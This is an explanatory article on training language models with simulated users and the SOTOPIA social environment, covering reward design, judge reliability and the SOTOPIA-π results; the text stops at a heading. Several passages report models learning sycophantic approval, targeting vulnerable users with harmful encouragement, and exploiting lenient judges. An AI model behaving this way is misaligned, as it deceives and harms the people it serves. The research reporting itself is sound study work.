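# Simulated Users and Social Environments for Training Relational Behavior in Language Models

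## What simulated partners are and what they are meant to teach

A user simulator is a program, now usually a language model, that produces the user's side of a conversation. Developers connect it to the language model they want to train or test and collect the resulting conversations. The simulator may play a customer, friend, patient, colleague or rival. A setting in which two or more such agents have roles, goals and a relationship to each other is called a social environment. Developers hope that practice in these settings will teach a model how to treat people, as well as how to give them correct answers. Their success depends both on whether simulated partners react as people do and on whether people's reactions are a sound guide to good treatment.

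### A bad plan over six turns

Suppose Ruth uses a companion app whose assistant talks to her like a friend. She and her husband have saved $18,000 toward an apartment. She wants to put the money into a former classmate's food truck and tell her husband afterwards, and she asks the assistant to say this is a good idea. It asks what her husband would think. She answers that he would only worry, and that she came for a friend, not a bank manager. The assistant says it can see why the truck excites her, but it can't support hiding the money from him. She replies, "Fine." Her next message is angry, because everybody talks to her like this. The assistant stops bringing up her husband and asks about the truck, and she admits she hasn't seen its accounts. She then says she will think about it and closes the app without thanking the assistant.

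A month later, Ruth might write to thank the assistant because she asked for the accounts and found two unpaid loans. Or the classmate might have found another investor and be doing well with the truck, while Ruth still holds the conversation against the assistant.

Much of the feedback used to train assistants is about single replies, such as when a paid rater compares two of them or a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ruth would have given a thumbs-down to the remark about hiding the money and a thumbs-up to a cheerful yes. A calmer rater who saw only one reply would do little better. The remark is candid the first time but nagging by the fifth, and the change of subject after her outburst looks evasive to someone who hasn't read the outburst. Scoring all six turns together fixes this problem but still leaves out the following month. Even Ruth's later verdict needs interpreting, because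 the assistant gave the same advice, based on the same information, in the ending where she resents it.

### Norms that depend on the relationship

Relational behavior is conduct whose quality depends on the parties' relationship and history. A relational norm is a standard for how someone in a relationship or role should treat the other party. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann, et al., 2025) sorts these norms by four functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything in return. Transaction means keeping track of benefits and repaying them. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers finding and keeping sexual partners. Each type of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others.

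On this account, a friend helps without keeping a tally, and most people would also want a friend to speak up about hidden savings. A teacher has an authority that a friend lacks, and may withhold an answer so that the student works it out. A counselor has to address a client's distress, where another professional could decline to. Earp and colleagues illustrate the last point with a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed. The chatbot answers that it cannot discuss his personal life and that he should look for other resources. This reply looks like a malfunction if it comes from a mental-health screener but a reasonable boundary if it comes from a math tutor, so one cannot judge it by its wording alone.

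Some evidence supports these distinctions. In a US sample, the strength of the norms that people attached to a relationship predicted their moral judgments of behavior within it better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. But Earp and colleagues stress that their model only describes what people expect of friends and bosses, and leaves open whether those expectations are right. Anyone who wants to train a language model to be a good friend therefore has to decide what a good friend should do, because data on human reactions can't settle that.

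### The training loop

Training with a simulated partner runs in a cycle:

1. The partner opens the conversation, and the trained model (the model whose behavior the training is to change) replies.
2. The partner answers that reply. The two alternate until one of them leaves or they reach a turn limit, which completes one episode.
3. A judge, either a language model or a person, scores the episode. In some designs the partner supplies the score itself. This number is the reward.
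4. An algorithm adjusts the trained model so that replies like those in the high-scoring episodes become more probable, and a new batch of episodes begins.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used a typical simulated user in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The simulator is given a short statement of what the user wants, such as having a text rewritten concisely. The model being trained is not given this statement and must infer the aim from the conversation, which lasts at most five exchanges. Two language-model judges, which are given the aim, each score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward.

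This is reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes as learning through trial and error. The model tries replies and is rewarded more for some than for others, without being shown a correct one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers instead train an existing model further on conversations they want it to imitate, so that it assigns high probability to what the speakers said. Schatzmann and colleagues point out that a system can learn from a record of past dialogues what earlier systems did most often, but not what would have worked best. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that nobody has demonstrated, and the model may then behave in ways nobody wanted.

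The quantity that reinforcement learning tries to increase is a sum of rewards over time. In the survey's notation it is

R = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₖ is the reward k steps ahead and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value. Suh and colleagues simplify this to one reward at the end of the episode. On either version the sum stops when the episode does. Ruth's gratitude or resentment a month later contributes exactly nothing to R unless someone builds that month into the simulation, or asks the judge to anticipate it.

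### Two jobs for one partner

In this loop, a simulated partner decides what happens next and may also supply the score. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats generating the user's turns and evaluating the agent as distinct roles. Reinforcement learning also represents them separately. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a conversation in state s moves to state s′ after the model takes action a, and the reward function assigns a number to that move. Ruth's answer of "fine" moves the conversation to a new state, while her click on a thumb icon supplies a reward.

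The simulated user can be wrong while the judge is right, and vice versa. Suppose a simulated Ruth gives up the food truck at the first gentle doubt. Even if the judge scores every episode correctly, the trained model learns that one mild remark is always enough, and it never learns to handle her anger. Now suppose the simulated Ruth sulks and argues just as the real one would, but the judge scores episodes by how contented she sounds at the end. Any transcript would pass for a real conversation, but the model would learn to approve the plan. Zhou and colleagues therefore report behavior and evaluation separately, and find that current simulators are more cooperative in conversation than people and more generous in their ratings.

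### Artifacts and vulnerabilities

A simulator artifact is a regularity in a simulated partner's reactions that real people do not share. Schatzmann and colleagues discuss flight-booking systems that learned to ask for the origin, destination, date, time, preferred airline, and window or aisle seat all at once. Their simulated users answered everything in perfect order. No simulator had a good model of how cooperative people are, so the simulated users did not become less forthcoming as the number of questions grew. The strategy was efficient with them, but a person on the telephone would have lost track of the questions.

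A human vulnerability is a real tendency of some people to reward treatment that harms them, and a simulator can reproduce it without making any mistake. Suppose that a simulator predicts every turn and every rating that the real Ruth, who asked for a yes, would produce. A model that says yes gets a delighted reply, a high score and a short, friendly episode, while a model that brings up her husband gets "fine" and then a quarrel. Training against this simulator pushes the model toward approval because the simulator copies Ruth perfectly.

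Real people seem to react this way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Some got a model that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that did not. Those with the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. Participants stated their intentions right after the chat, so the study does not show whether they later acted on them. The effects hardly changed after controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, which suggests that the risk is not limited to a few gullible people.

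Records of actual use suggest the same pattern as the example of Ruth and the cheerful yes, with approval first and regret later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher where people talked about relationships. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted for them and later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me." The data are observational, and users who leave feedback may differ from those who don't.

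Such a tendency can do damage even when it is rare. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on the ratings of simulated users who described temptations such as substance abuse to a therapy chatbot. Some of these users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from cues in their background and encourage them, while still giving the others proper advice. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would behave like that 2%. It does indicate that if such people exist, training on their feedback will teach a model to target them, and that the model's average behavior across all users can still look fine.

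Inside the simulation, an artifact of the simulation and a human vulnerability look the same because exploiting either one raises the reward. A more lifelike partner removes the artifact but reproduces the vulnerability more faithfully. Addressing the vulnerability requires changing the scoring, for example by using a judge with some standard other than the partner's satisfaction, or by making the episode long enough for the partner's regret to appear.

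### Why simulate, and how the practice began

Developers usually train with simulated users instead of people because simulation is cheaper and faster. Reinforcement learning needs more conversations than any recruitment budget could cover. One research group in the 2006 survey worked with a dialogue system that had on the order of 10⁸⁷ possible states, when the available collections held around a thousand annotated dialogues. A simulator also lets the system try moves that don't appear in any recorded dialogue. Suh and colleagues add that simulation spares people from dealing with undertrained models, which matters much more when the model is supposed to comfort someone than when it books flights.

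The practice grew out of research on spoken-dialogue systems, the telephone programs that booked flights and cinema tickets. Early simulated users followed fixed rules, so they lacked the variety of real callers. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical user that chose each action based only on the system's last one, using probabilities estimated from recorded dialogues. Because it had no memory, it could give New York as both its origin and its destination. Later designs added a goal that stayed fixed throughout the call, and then a rudimentary memory of what the simulated user had already said.

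Researchers soon found that the choice of simulator mattered. In 2005 Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, fitted three simulated users to the same 697 recorded dialogues and trained a booking strategy with each for 100,000 cycles. Strategies earned points for each piece of information they obtained and confirmed, and lost one point for each action. The strategy trained with the memoryless user scored 129.9 when tested on that user, 20% better than the best hand-written system. It scored only 62.9 on the most sophisticated user, far below good hand-written systems. The strategies trained with the other two users still performed well on the memoryless one. Testing a strategy only on the user it had trained with, which was standard practice at the time, would have missed the memoryless-trained strategy's failure.

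The agenda-based simulator was a popular design by the late 2000s. As *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) explains, the simulator picks a goal at random, hides it from the dialogue system, and keeps an agenda that it updates after every turn. The same text calls the difference between simulated and human users the major limitation of training this way. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) kept the agenda for deciding what the user would do and added a neural network to put the decision into words. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) lists three families of simulator: agenda-based ones, neural ones that learn from data, and those built on large language models.

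There are two kinds of language-model simulator. A role-playing simulator is a general assistant model instructed to act as a user, perhaps with a given goal and temperament. It is simple to set up and requires no human data, and Suh and colleagues describe it as the most common approach. A learned simulator is made by supervised fine-tuning on what real users wrote. Both can produce conversation too open-ended for an agenda of cities and dates, which makes it possible to simulate friendships and quarrels, including those in SOTOPIA, where language models play both parties in invented social encounters. But a role-playing simulator is not fitted to records of human behavior, whereas even the crude simulated user of 1997 took its probabilities from real calls. One of the instructions Suh and colleagues tried was to be impatient and expect fast answers. The simulator will act impatient, but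 nothing in the instruction ensures that it does so in the way impatient people do.

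## How SOTOPIA stages and scores a social encounter

SOTOPIA stages text-only encounters in which each party has a private goal. Either party can be a language model or a person. In *SOTOPIA* (2023), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues presented it as a test of social skill and suggested that its automatic scores might later serve as training rewards. Other researchers have since used them that way. What a model can learn from SOTOPIA about treating people depends on its situations and scoring criteria.

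### Characters, relationships and scenarios

GPT-4, the strongest model in the original tests, wrote most of the material. It generated 40 characters, each with an age, an occupation, personality traits, moral values, a decision-making style, a piece of public information and a secret. It also proposed relationships between pairs of characters. SOTOPIA has five relationship types: family, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances and strangers. The researchers corrected profiles and relationships that made no sense.

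SOTOPIA has 90 scenarios. For 60 of them, GPT-4 reworked short descriptions from existing datasets on everyday norms, social reasoning and bargaining. The researchers told it to find a point on which the two sides might at first disagree. The other 30 came from templates filled with data on second-hand sales and on people looking for a mutual friend. The researchers checked every scenario and threw out 10%. They then drew five pairs of characters for each of the 90 they kept, choosing pairs whose relationship suited the scenario, such as relatives for a family dinner. This gave 450 tasks.

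Both agents know the scenario, but each knows only its own goal. How much an agent sees of the other's profile depends on their relationship:

- Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret.
- Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information.
- Strangers see nothing.

### Selling a chair

In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100, and another person is interested in it. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so no price satisfies both.

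The agents take turns. At each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture such as a smile, perform a physical action such as playing music, do nothing, or leave. It writes speech, gestures, and physical actions as text, so a hug is a line saying that one agent hugs the other. The environment adds each action to the transcript, which both agents can read. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because they found that people could normally finish most tasks within it.

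Suppose the buyer smiles and offers $70. The seller answers that the chair belonged to his grandmother and asks for $95. The buyer runs a hand along the seat, points out a crack and offers $80. The seller does nothing for a turn. The buyer goes up to $85, the seller accepts, and the buyer leaves with the chair. The scenario mentions neither a crack nor a grandmother. The two models made these up, and SOTOPIA cannot check them because it does not simulate the chair. If the two characters were friends, the buyer could have read in the seller's profile that he values fairness and appealed to that, while a stranger would have had to guess what he values.

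The judge then scores each agent separately, using the transcript and both agents' goals and backgrounds, so it has more information than either agent had. At $85, each agent has missed its target by $5, and the judge has to score how far that result meets the agent's goal.

### Seven scores and their average

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues call the scoring scheme SOTOPIA-EVAL. It has seven dimensions:

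| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information it gained |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the encounter improved or damaged its relationship with the other party, and its reputation |
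| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke moral rules or laws |

The last two have no positive scores because the designers regard keeping secrets and obeying rules as the least one can expect. The formal definition of the environment keeps the seven numbers separate. The overall score is their plain average:

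S = (goal + believability + knowledge + relationship + financial + secret + rules) / 7

With these ranges, S runs from about −4.3 to 5.7. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) also averages the seven dimensions, but scores the financial one from 0 to 10. This raises the maximum to about 6.4 and means a financial loss can't receive a negative score, so overall scores from different papers may not be comparable.

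*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a project that trained models in SOTOPIA, gave its human raters a complete scoring example. Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy with him. He argues for it, adapts to Noah's objections and offers to buy him a boba tea, and Noah agrees. Donovan gets 9 for his goal, 9 for believability, 3 for the relationship, 2 for knowledge, and −1 for the cost of the tea. He gets 0 for secrets and 0 for social rules because he kept his secret and broke no rules. The seven scores total 22 and average 3.14.

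Now imagine two other evenings. On one, Donovan only gets Noah to agree to a comedy next week, which earns 7 for the goal, and the relationship stays at 3. On the other he keeps at it until Noah gives in, which earns 9 for the goal but only 1 for the relationship. If the other scores stay the same, both evenings total 20 and average 2.86. The change in the overall score is

ΔS = (Δgoal + Δrelationship) / 7 = (2 − 2) / 7 = 0

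The two points also cancel if the relationship score falls from 1 to −1, which means Donovan has made the friendship worse.

If the average becomes the reward, both evenings are rewarded equally. The model would get a higher reward for wearing Noah down if this gained three points on the goal and lost two on the friendship. Some trade-offs of this kind are defensible, as when a friend objects to a bad plan and accepts some coolness for the sake of something more important. But the average weighs the goal against the relationship in the same way for a spouse as for a stranger at a yard sale, while the relational norms that Earp and colleagues describe differ between relationships. Giving the relationship a larger weight increases the penalty for damaging it but doesn't rule damage out. To rule some damage out altogether, a designer needs a floor, such as no reward for any episode with a negative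 relationship score.

The average can also rise while one of its component scores falls. Yu and colleagues started with an imitation-trained model and rewarded it for goals, knowledge and relationships. Its average over the 90 scenarios rose from 3.55 to 3.94, but its secret score fell from −0.09 to −0.61.

In practice, some dimensions hardly affect the average, so overall scores are almost useless for comparing models on them. In the original tests, GPT-4's seven scores added up to about 10 points more than those of MPT-30b-chat, the weakest model. Goal completion and believability accounted for 6.6 of those points, relationship for 1.4, and social rules for 0.02.

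### How closely GPT-4 agreed with people

Having people score every episode would be slow and expensive, so the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could do it. They sampled about 200 episodes (222 by the paper's detailed count, 42 of which had at least one human player). Two crowd workers who had passed a qualification test scored each episode without knowing which characters were models. GPT-4 received the same instructions.

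The human raters agreed with each other moderately, with a kappa of 0.503. To calculate it, the researchers first merged each 11-point scale into five bands. Kappa is then

κ = (p − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

where p is the share of cases in which two raters chose the same band and 1/5 is the share that random choice would produce. A kappa of 0.503 means that they chose the same band about 60% of the time. It is also an average over seven very different figures, shown here next to the correlations between GPT-4's scores and the human ones:

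| Dimension | Agreement among people (κ) | GPT-4 and people, model playing | GPT-4 and people, human playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.95 | 0.22 | not reported |

Agreement was highest on secrets, probably because most characters revealed none and both raters entered a zero. Without secrets, rules and finances, the mean kappa falls to 0.28. On the relationship, the dimension that matters most here, two raters chose the same band only about a third of the time. Their scores may still have been close, since the paper also reports 95% pairwise agreement for this dimension. Two raters who agree that a friendship improved a little can easily give scores on either side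 of a boundary between bands.

GPT-4's scores agreed most closely with human scores on goal completion. Its correlation of 0.56 on the relationship dimension is respectable, but its scores there account for less than a third of the variation in the human ones (0.56² ≈ 0.31). The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters, with some caution, on some dimensions when a model was playing, and only on goal completion when a person was.

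A judge can rank performances much as people do and still score them higher, so a high correlation doesn't rule out leniency. When GPT-4 differed from the human average, it more often scored higher, and on secrets and social rules it often scored above both human raters. Llama-2-70b-chat, a model from Meta, averaged −0.11 on social rules when GPT-4 judged it and −0.67 when people judged a smaller sample of its episodes. Its believability score was 8.10 from GPT-4 and 4.28 from people. A judge this lenient on believability would have trouble noticing when a simulated partner isn't behaving like a person.

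More detailed instructions did not bring GPT-4's scores closer to people's. When the researchers described what each band of scores meant, the correlation between the two rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 for relationship. For social rules it fell from 0.33 to −0.59, so GPT-4 now tended to give higher scores where people gave lower ones.

### Later checks on the judge

This validation covered only the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but later projects have relied on it to support using other judges. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) uses the newer GPT-4o and cites the original comparison to justify this. It also tries judges from Anthropic and Meta, but warns that nobody had validated them against people within SOTOPIA.

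Yu and colleagues partially checked GPT-4o's scores against human ratings. Four in-house raters scored goal completion in 28 conversations on difficult scenarios for each of several models. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.87, depending on the model, which is about as high as the 2023 result or higher. GPT-4o's average scores were 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than the raters'. The team did not check its scores for the relationship or social rules, where a check was more necessary.

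*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a different task. Three experts compared pairs of single replies in 152 social situations and said whether the first was better, the second was better, both were good or both were poor. Other trained human annotators matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models matched it between 43% and 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. These results don't translate directly to SOTOPIA, whose judge grades a whole episode on fixed scales rather than comparing two replies to the same situation. Still, the 2023 correlations may have been easier to achieve because the performances differed so much in quality. Training often requires a judge to distinguish between two attempts by the same model, which is closer to the task in *Social Arena*.

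### People and GPT-4 on the hard tasks

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues also selected 20 tasks, known as SOTOPIA-hard, for a comparison with people. For each task, they estimated the highest score any model might plausibly reach (its average plus three standard deviations) and the lowest GPT-4 might plausibly get (its average minus three standard deviations). They kept the tasks with the largest gap between the two, which favors tasks on which GPT-4 did badly or inconsistently. Later versions of the set differ, and the one Yu and colleagues used has 14 scenarios with ten pairs of characters each.

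People played these tasks 20 times with each other and 40 times with GPT-4, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 scored 4.85 on goal completion when playing with people. People scored 5.95 when playing with GPT-4 and 6.15 when playing with each other. Human raters also scored people higher in the games between people and GPT-4, giving people 6.53 and GPT-4 5.25. The model tested is now more than three years old, so these results no longer show what current models can do, but they are still useful for seeing what the scoring rewards.

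When bargaining for a phone with a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so further bargaining could only push the price above its target. A human buyer argued that the phone had no warranty and might not be new, and offered $400. When two characters had to agree on what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people tended to hold out for their own choice. Opening at the target price is plainly a weakness in a negotiation with a stranger, but sharing the choice of music is harder to call a weakness, since many friends would want to settle the matter that way. Sharing the choice still lowers the goal completion score, and the relationship scores did not make up for it. In the games between people and GPT-4, the relationship scores were 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.60 for the people, too close to count as a difference.

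The plain average of the seven scores nearly hides the result. With GPT-4 as the rater, the average for the same games is 2.59 for GPT-4 and 2.68 for people. People lead by 1.1 points on goals but by only 0.09 on the average, partly because goals are just one of the seven scores and partly because people lost 0.60 points on social rules, where GPT-4 lost none.

Human raters found GPT-4 about as believable as the human players, scoring it 8.48 against 8.53 and 8.43. But GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and before answering it habitually repeated what the other party had said. A character can therefore seem natural to someone reading a transcript and still talk quite differently from a person.

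### What the relationship and social-rules scores miss

The relationship score is useful because the judge compares the parties' relationship before and after the encounter. A buyer who gets the chair for $80 by insulting the seller should lose points. The guidance for human raters sensibly gives an ordinary agreement a 0 or a 1, and reserves 5 for strangers who become best friends and −5 for people who will never speak to each other again.

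But the judge has little information about the relationship before the conversation. GPT-4 wrote a background story for each related pair, but the researchers left these stories out of their experiments. They kept only a label, such as "friends," which helps determine who can appear in a scenario and how much of each other's profiles they see. Family members, friends and lovers all see the same amount. Although SOTOPIA supplies a good deal of information about each character, a pair of friends has no old quarrel or unreturned favor unless one of the models invents it during the conversation. Later work has linked episodes together to give pairs a shared past.

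The characters also face no real consequences. The instructions in the bargaining scenarios promise a penalty for a bad price and a bonus for a good one, but neither exists outside the text. In one episode, two death-row inmates talk shortly before one of them is to die, although the profiles SOTOPIA combined with this scenario describe a police officer and a lawyer who seem to lead ordinary lives. The officer begins by revealing her secret, that she covered up a crime for her brother. A person in her position would have to live with the results, but the model playing her only loses some points on the secret dimension and plays someone else in the next episode.

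The social-rules score penalizes offenses. A rude remark lowers it slightly, and a serious crime lowers it to −10. This can discourage a model from threatening people, but a friend can fail someone without breaking any rule. Suppose SOTOPIA cast a model as Ruth's friend and she asked it to approve of putting the family savings into the food truck. If the model cheerfully said yes, its relationship score would probably rise, and a judge might well find no broken rules.

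None of the seven dimensions measures whether the other party is better off. Each agent is scored on its own goal, knowledge, money and secret. Ruth would receive her own scores, but they would not count toward her friend's average. Similarly, a seller who talks a buyer into overpaying for the chair gains on two dimensions, and loses on others only if the judge counts the sales talk as a lie or thinks the buyer resents the deal.

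*SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), a successor platform, lets researchers build their own simulations through a web interface. It supports groups as well as pairs and was stress-tested with up to 150 agents. More varied situations would be useful because skill in one kind of relationship may not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues found that models' ranking in interactions between friends poorly predicted their ranking between family members or between boss and subordinate, a difference hidden by a score averaged across relationships.

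Who decides what counts as good treatment remains a problem even with a larger cast. In the original experiments, GPT-4 wrote the characters and most of the scenarios, often played one or both parts, and then graded the result. If it wrongly assumed that friends always welcome long and polite explanations, it could write friends who welcome them, respond warmly to them when playing a friend, and give the relationship a high score. Nothing in the automatic process would catch the mistake. The researchers had some protection because they drew on datasets about human norms, edited the scenarios themselves and had people rate a sample. But the human ratings were weakest as a check on relationships and social rules, where a check matters most. Raters often put the same relationship in different bands, and although they agreed well on social rules, GPT-4's scores matched theirs poorly.

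## Training on social goals inside simulated encounters

SOTOPIA can supply both the conversations and the scores that the training loop needs. Since 2024, at least four projects have used it to train small models of seven or eight billion parameters, and in each, the developers mainly select for or reward goal completion. Before training, a developer has to decide who writes the conversations.

### One author or two speakers

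The option that takes the least compute is to have one model write the whole conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared this with SOTOPIA's usual setup, in which two separate agents have private goals. They ran 450 episodes per setup with GPT-3.5 and again with Mixtral, an open model, and used GPT-4 to score them. Characters written by a single model scored significantly higher on goal completion, and human raters found their conversations more natural.

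Part of the advantage came from knowledge that no speaker could have had. In one task, two strangers at a party each have a list of their own friends and must find the friend they share. A scripted conversation has a single author, which sees both lists, so one character soon asks whether the other knows Jacob, the shared friend. The scripted characters mostly skipped finding out what the other person knew. On average, the right name first came up 13% of the way through a scripted conversation, compared with 39% when separate agents were talking.

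In bargaining episodes, a single author apparently steers both characters toward agreement, in addition to knowing both their prices. In a third arrangement, the agents were separate but each knew the other's goal and secrets. These agents found the mutual friend about as well as the single author did, so missing information accounted for the difference in that task. In bargaining, they still scored well below the single author. Buyers and sellers scripted by a single author struck a deal in 94% of episodes, while ordinary separate agents did so in 30% and tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

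A model trained on such scripts picks up both habits. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted episodes and then tested it as a separate agent. After training, it closed 93% of its deals, which raised its goal scores, but the researchers attributed this to an agreeable style rather than better negotiating. It barely improved in the party scenario. In one example it guessed single names, first Chris and then Demetrius, as the scripted characters do, but it could not see the second list that had made their guesses right. Human raters found its conversations as natural as the scripts, so their naturalness ratings did not reveal the problem.

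A script about Ruth and her food truck would have the same defect. The author knows that Ruth hasn't seen the truck's accounts, so the author can make her friend ask about them in the opening line. A model trained on that script would learn to start with a lucky guess, but it needs to learn how to find out what Ruth hasn't said.

### Imitating GPT-4, then itself

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) kept the two speakers separate. It trained Mistral-7B, a small open model that was poor at SOTOPIA's tasks, in two rounds.

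GPT-4 first wrote new scenarios and goals, using prompts from three collections on everyday social life, and nobody checked the results. In one published example, a character has wrongly accused a close friend of spreading private information and wants to apologize. The accused friend's goal is to understand the accused friend's feelings, evidently because the model mixed up the two characters. Training worked despite such errors, and none of the training tasks overlapped with the test tasks.

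Each round used 100 tasks, with ten pairs of characters per task. In the first round GPT-4 played both characters and then rated how well each had reached its goal. For each task and role, the researchers kept the two best episodes of the ten, plus others that passed a threshold based on average scores. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B to reproduce GPT-4's dialogue in these episodes (behavior cloning). In the second round, which the researchers call self-reinforcement, the fine-tuned model played both characters, GPT-4 rated the episodes, and the model trained on the top 20% of its own episodes for each task.

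The judge's score only determines which episodes to keep. The model learns to imitate the kept episodes and never trains on the rejected ones as examples of what to avoid. Since the second round ranks episodes within each task, the best two of ten may still be bad if the task is hard. The model also learns to imitate every turn of a kept episode, including turns that did nothing for the goal or set it back.

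### The judge and the human raters drift apart

For the main test, each model played SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios with GPT-3.5 as its partner. Both GPT-4 and human raters scored goal completion in a sample of 28 episodes per model:

| Model | GPT-4's score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behavior cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
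| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The fully trained model scored almost as high as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was the judge, but about a point lower when people were. Training raised its score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings and by 1.40 in the human ratings, a little more than half as much. The model trained only to imitate GPT-4 ranked above GPT-3.5 in GPT-4's ratings but below it in the human ratings.

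With 28 episodes per model, these comparisons are noisy. On the human scores, the trained model falls below GPT-4, but the gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and its improvement over the untrained model just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The widening difference is more persuasive across the rows together than in any single row, although SOTOPIA-π did not test the widening itself.

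Selecting by an imperfect score would be expected to produce such a pattern. Write the judge's score for an episode as

J = H + E

where H is the score people would give and E is the judge's error. Episodes with a high J tend to have a high H, but they also tend to have a high E. If H and E vary independently and are roughly normally distributed, the part of a selected episode's lead over the average that is due to error is

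1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and human ones. SOTOPIA's original validation put ρ for goal completion at 0.71, which makes this share about one half. An episode that the judge scores two points above the average would then really be about one point better.

Random errors of this kind would do limited harm, because they contain no pattern for a model to learn. Errors do more damage when they are tied to something visible in the text, such as a character announcing that everyone is now happy with the outcome. A model can copy that, and the next round of selection then starts from conversations that contain more of it.

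This can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the widening appeared after the model imitated GPT-4 and before it trained on any of its own episodes. Self-reinforcement without imitation left a difference of 0.64, the same as for GPT-4. A small model may pick up GPT-4's phrasing more easily than its judgment, and a GPT-4 judge may give too much credit for the phrasing. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of selection. The judge was also worse at telling the fully trained model's good episodes from its bad ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human goal scores for that model, compared with 0.76 for the untrained one.

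### Better relationships, and a partner who gets more

Although selection was based only on goals, human raters also saw improvement in other areas. On the hard tasks, their relationship score rose from −0.64 for the untrained model to 1.27 for the fully trained one, and their social-rules score rose from −1.57 to −0.46, both statistically significant changes. Some of this is basic competence, since the untrained model was often hard to talk to, and believability also rose by two points. Still, the trained model's relationship score was at least as good as GPT-4's 0.95, and because people gave these ratings, a lenient automated judge can't explain them.

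The partner's scores suggest how the model may have achieved this. Human raters scored the partner, GPT-3.5, at 2.98 on its own goal when it faced the untrained model and 5.55 when it faced the fully trained one, well above the trained model's own 4.29. When GPT-4 played the same tasks, it scored 5.25 and its partner scored 3.64. SOTOPIA-π interprets the rising scores on both sides as a sign of more agreements that satisfy everyone. The scores would also fit a model that gives in too easily, since giving in tends to please the other party and would raise the relationship score too. That might be fine between friends choosing music, but it would be a poor trait in an assistant bargaining for someone, and a worse one in a friend whom Ruth is pressing to agree.

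One small safety test is mildly reassuring. One character's goal was to injure a third person, and another character tried to talk him out of it. Over nine episodes per role, the untrained model went ahead with the plan every time it was measured, while the fully trained model and GPT-4 each did so 44% of the time. As the peacemaker, the trained model offered an average of 2.9 different alternatives, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4. But dropping the plan means failing the assigned goal, so it is hard to see how selecting for success at goals taught the model this restraint.

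### Credit for single utterances

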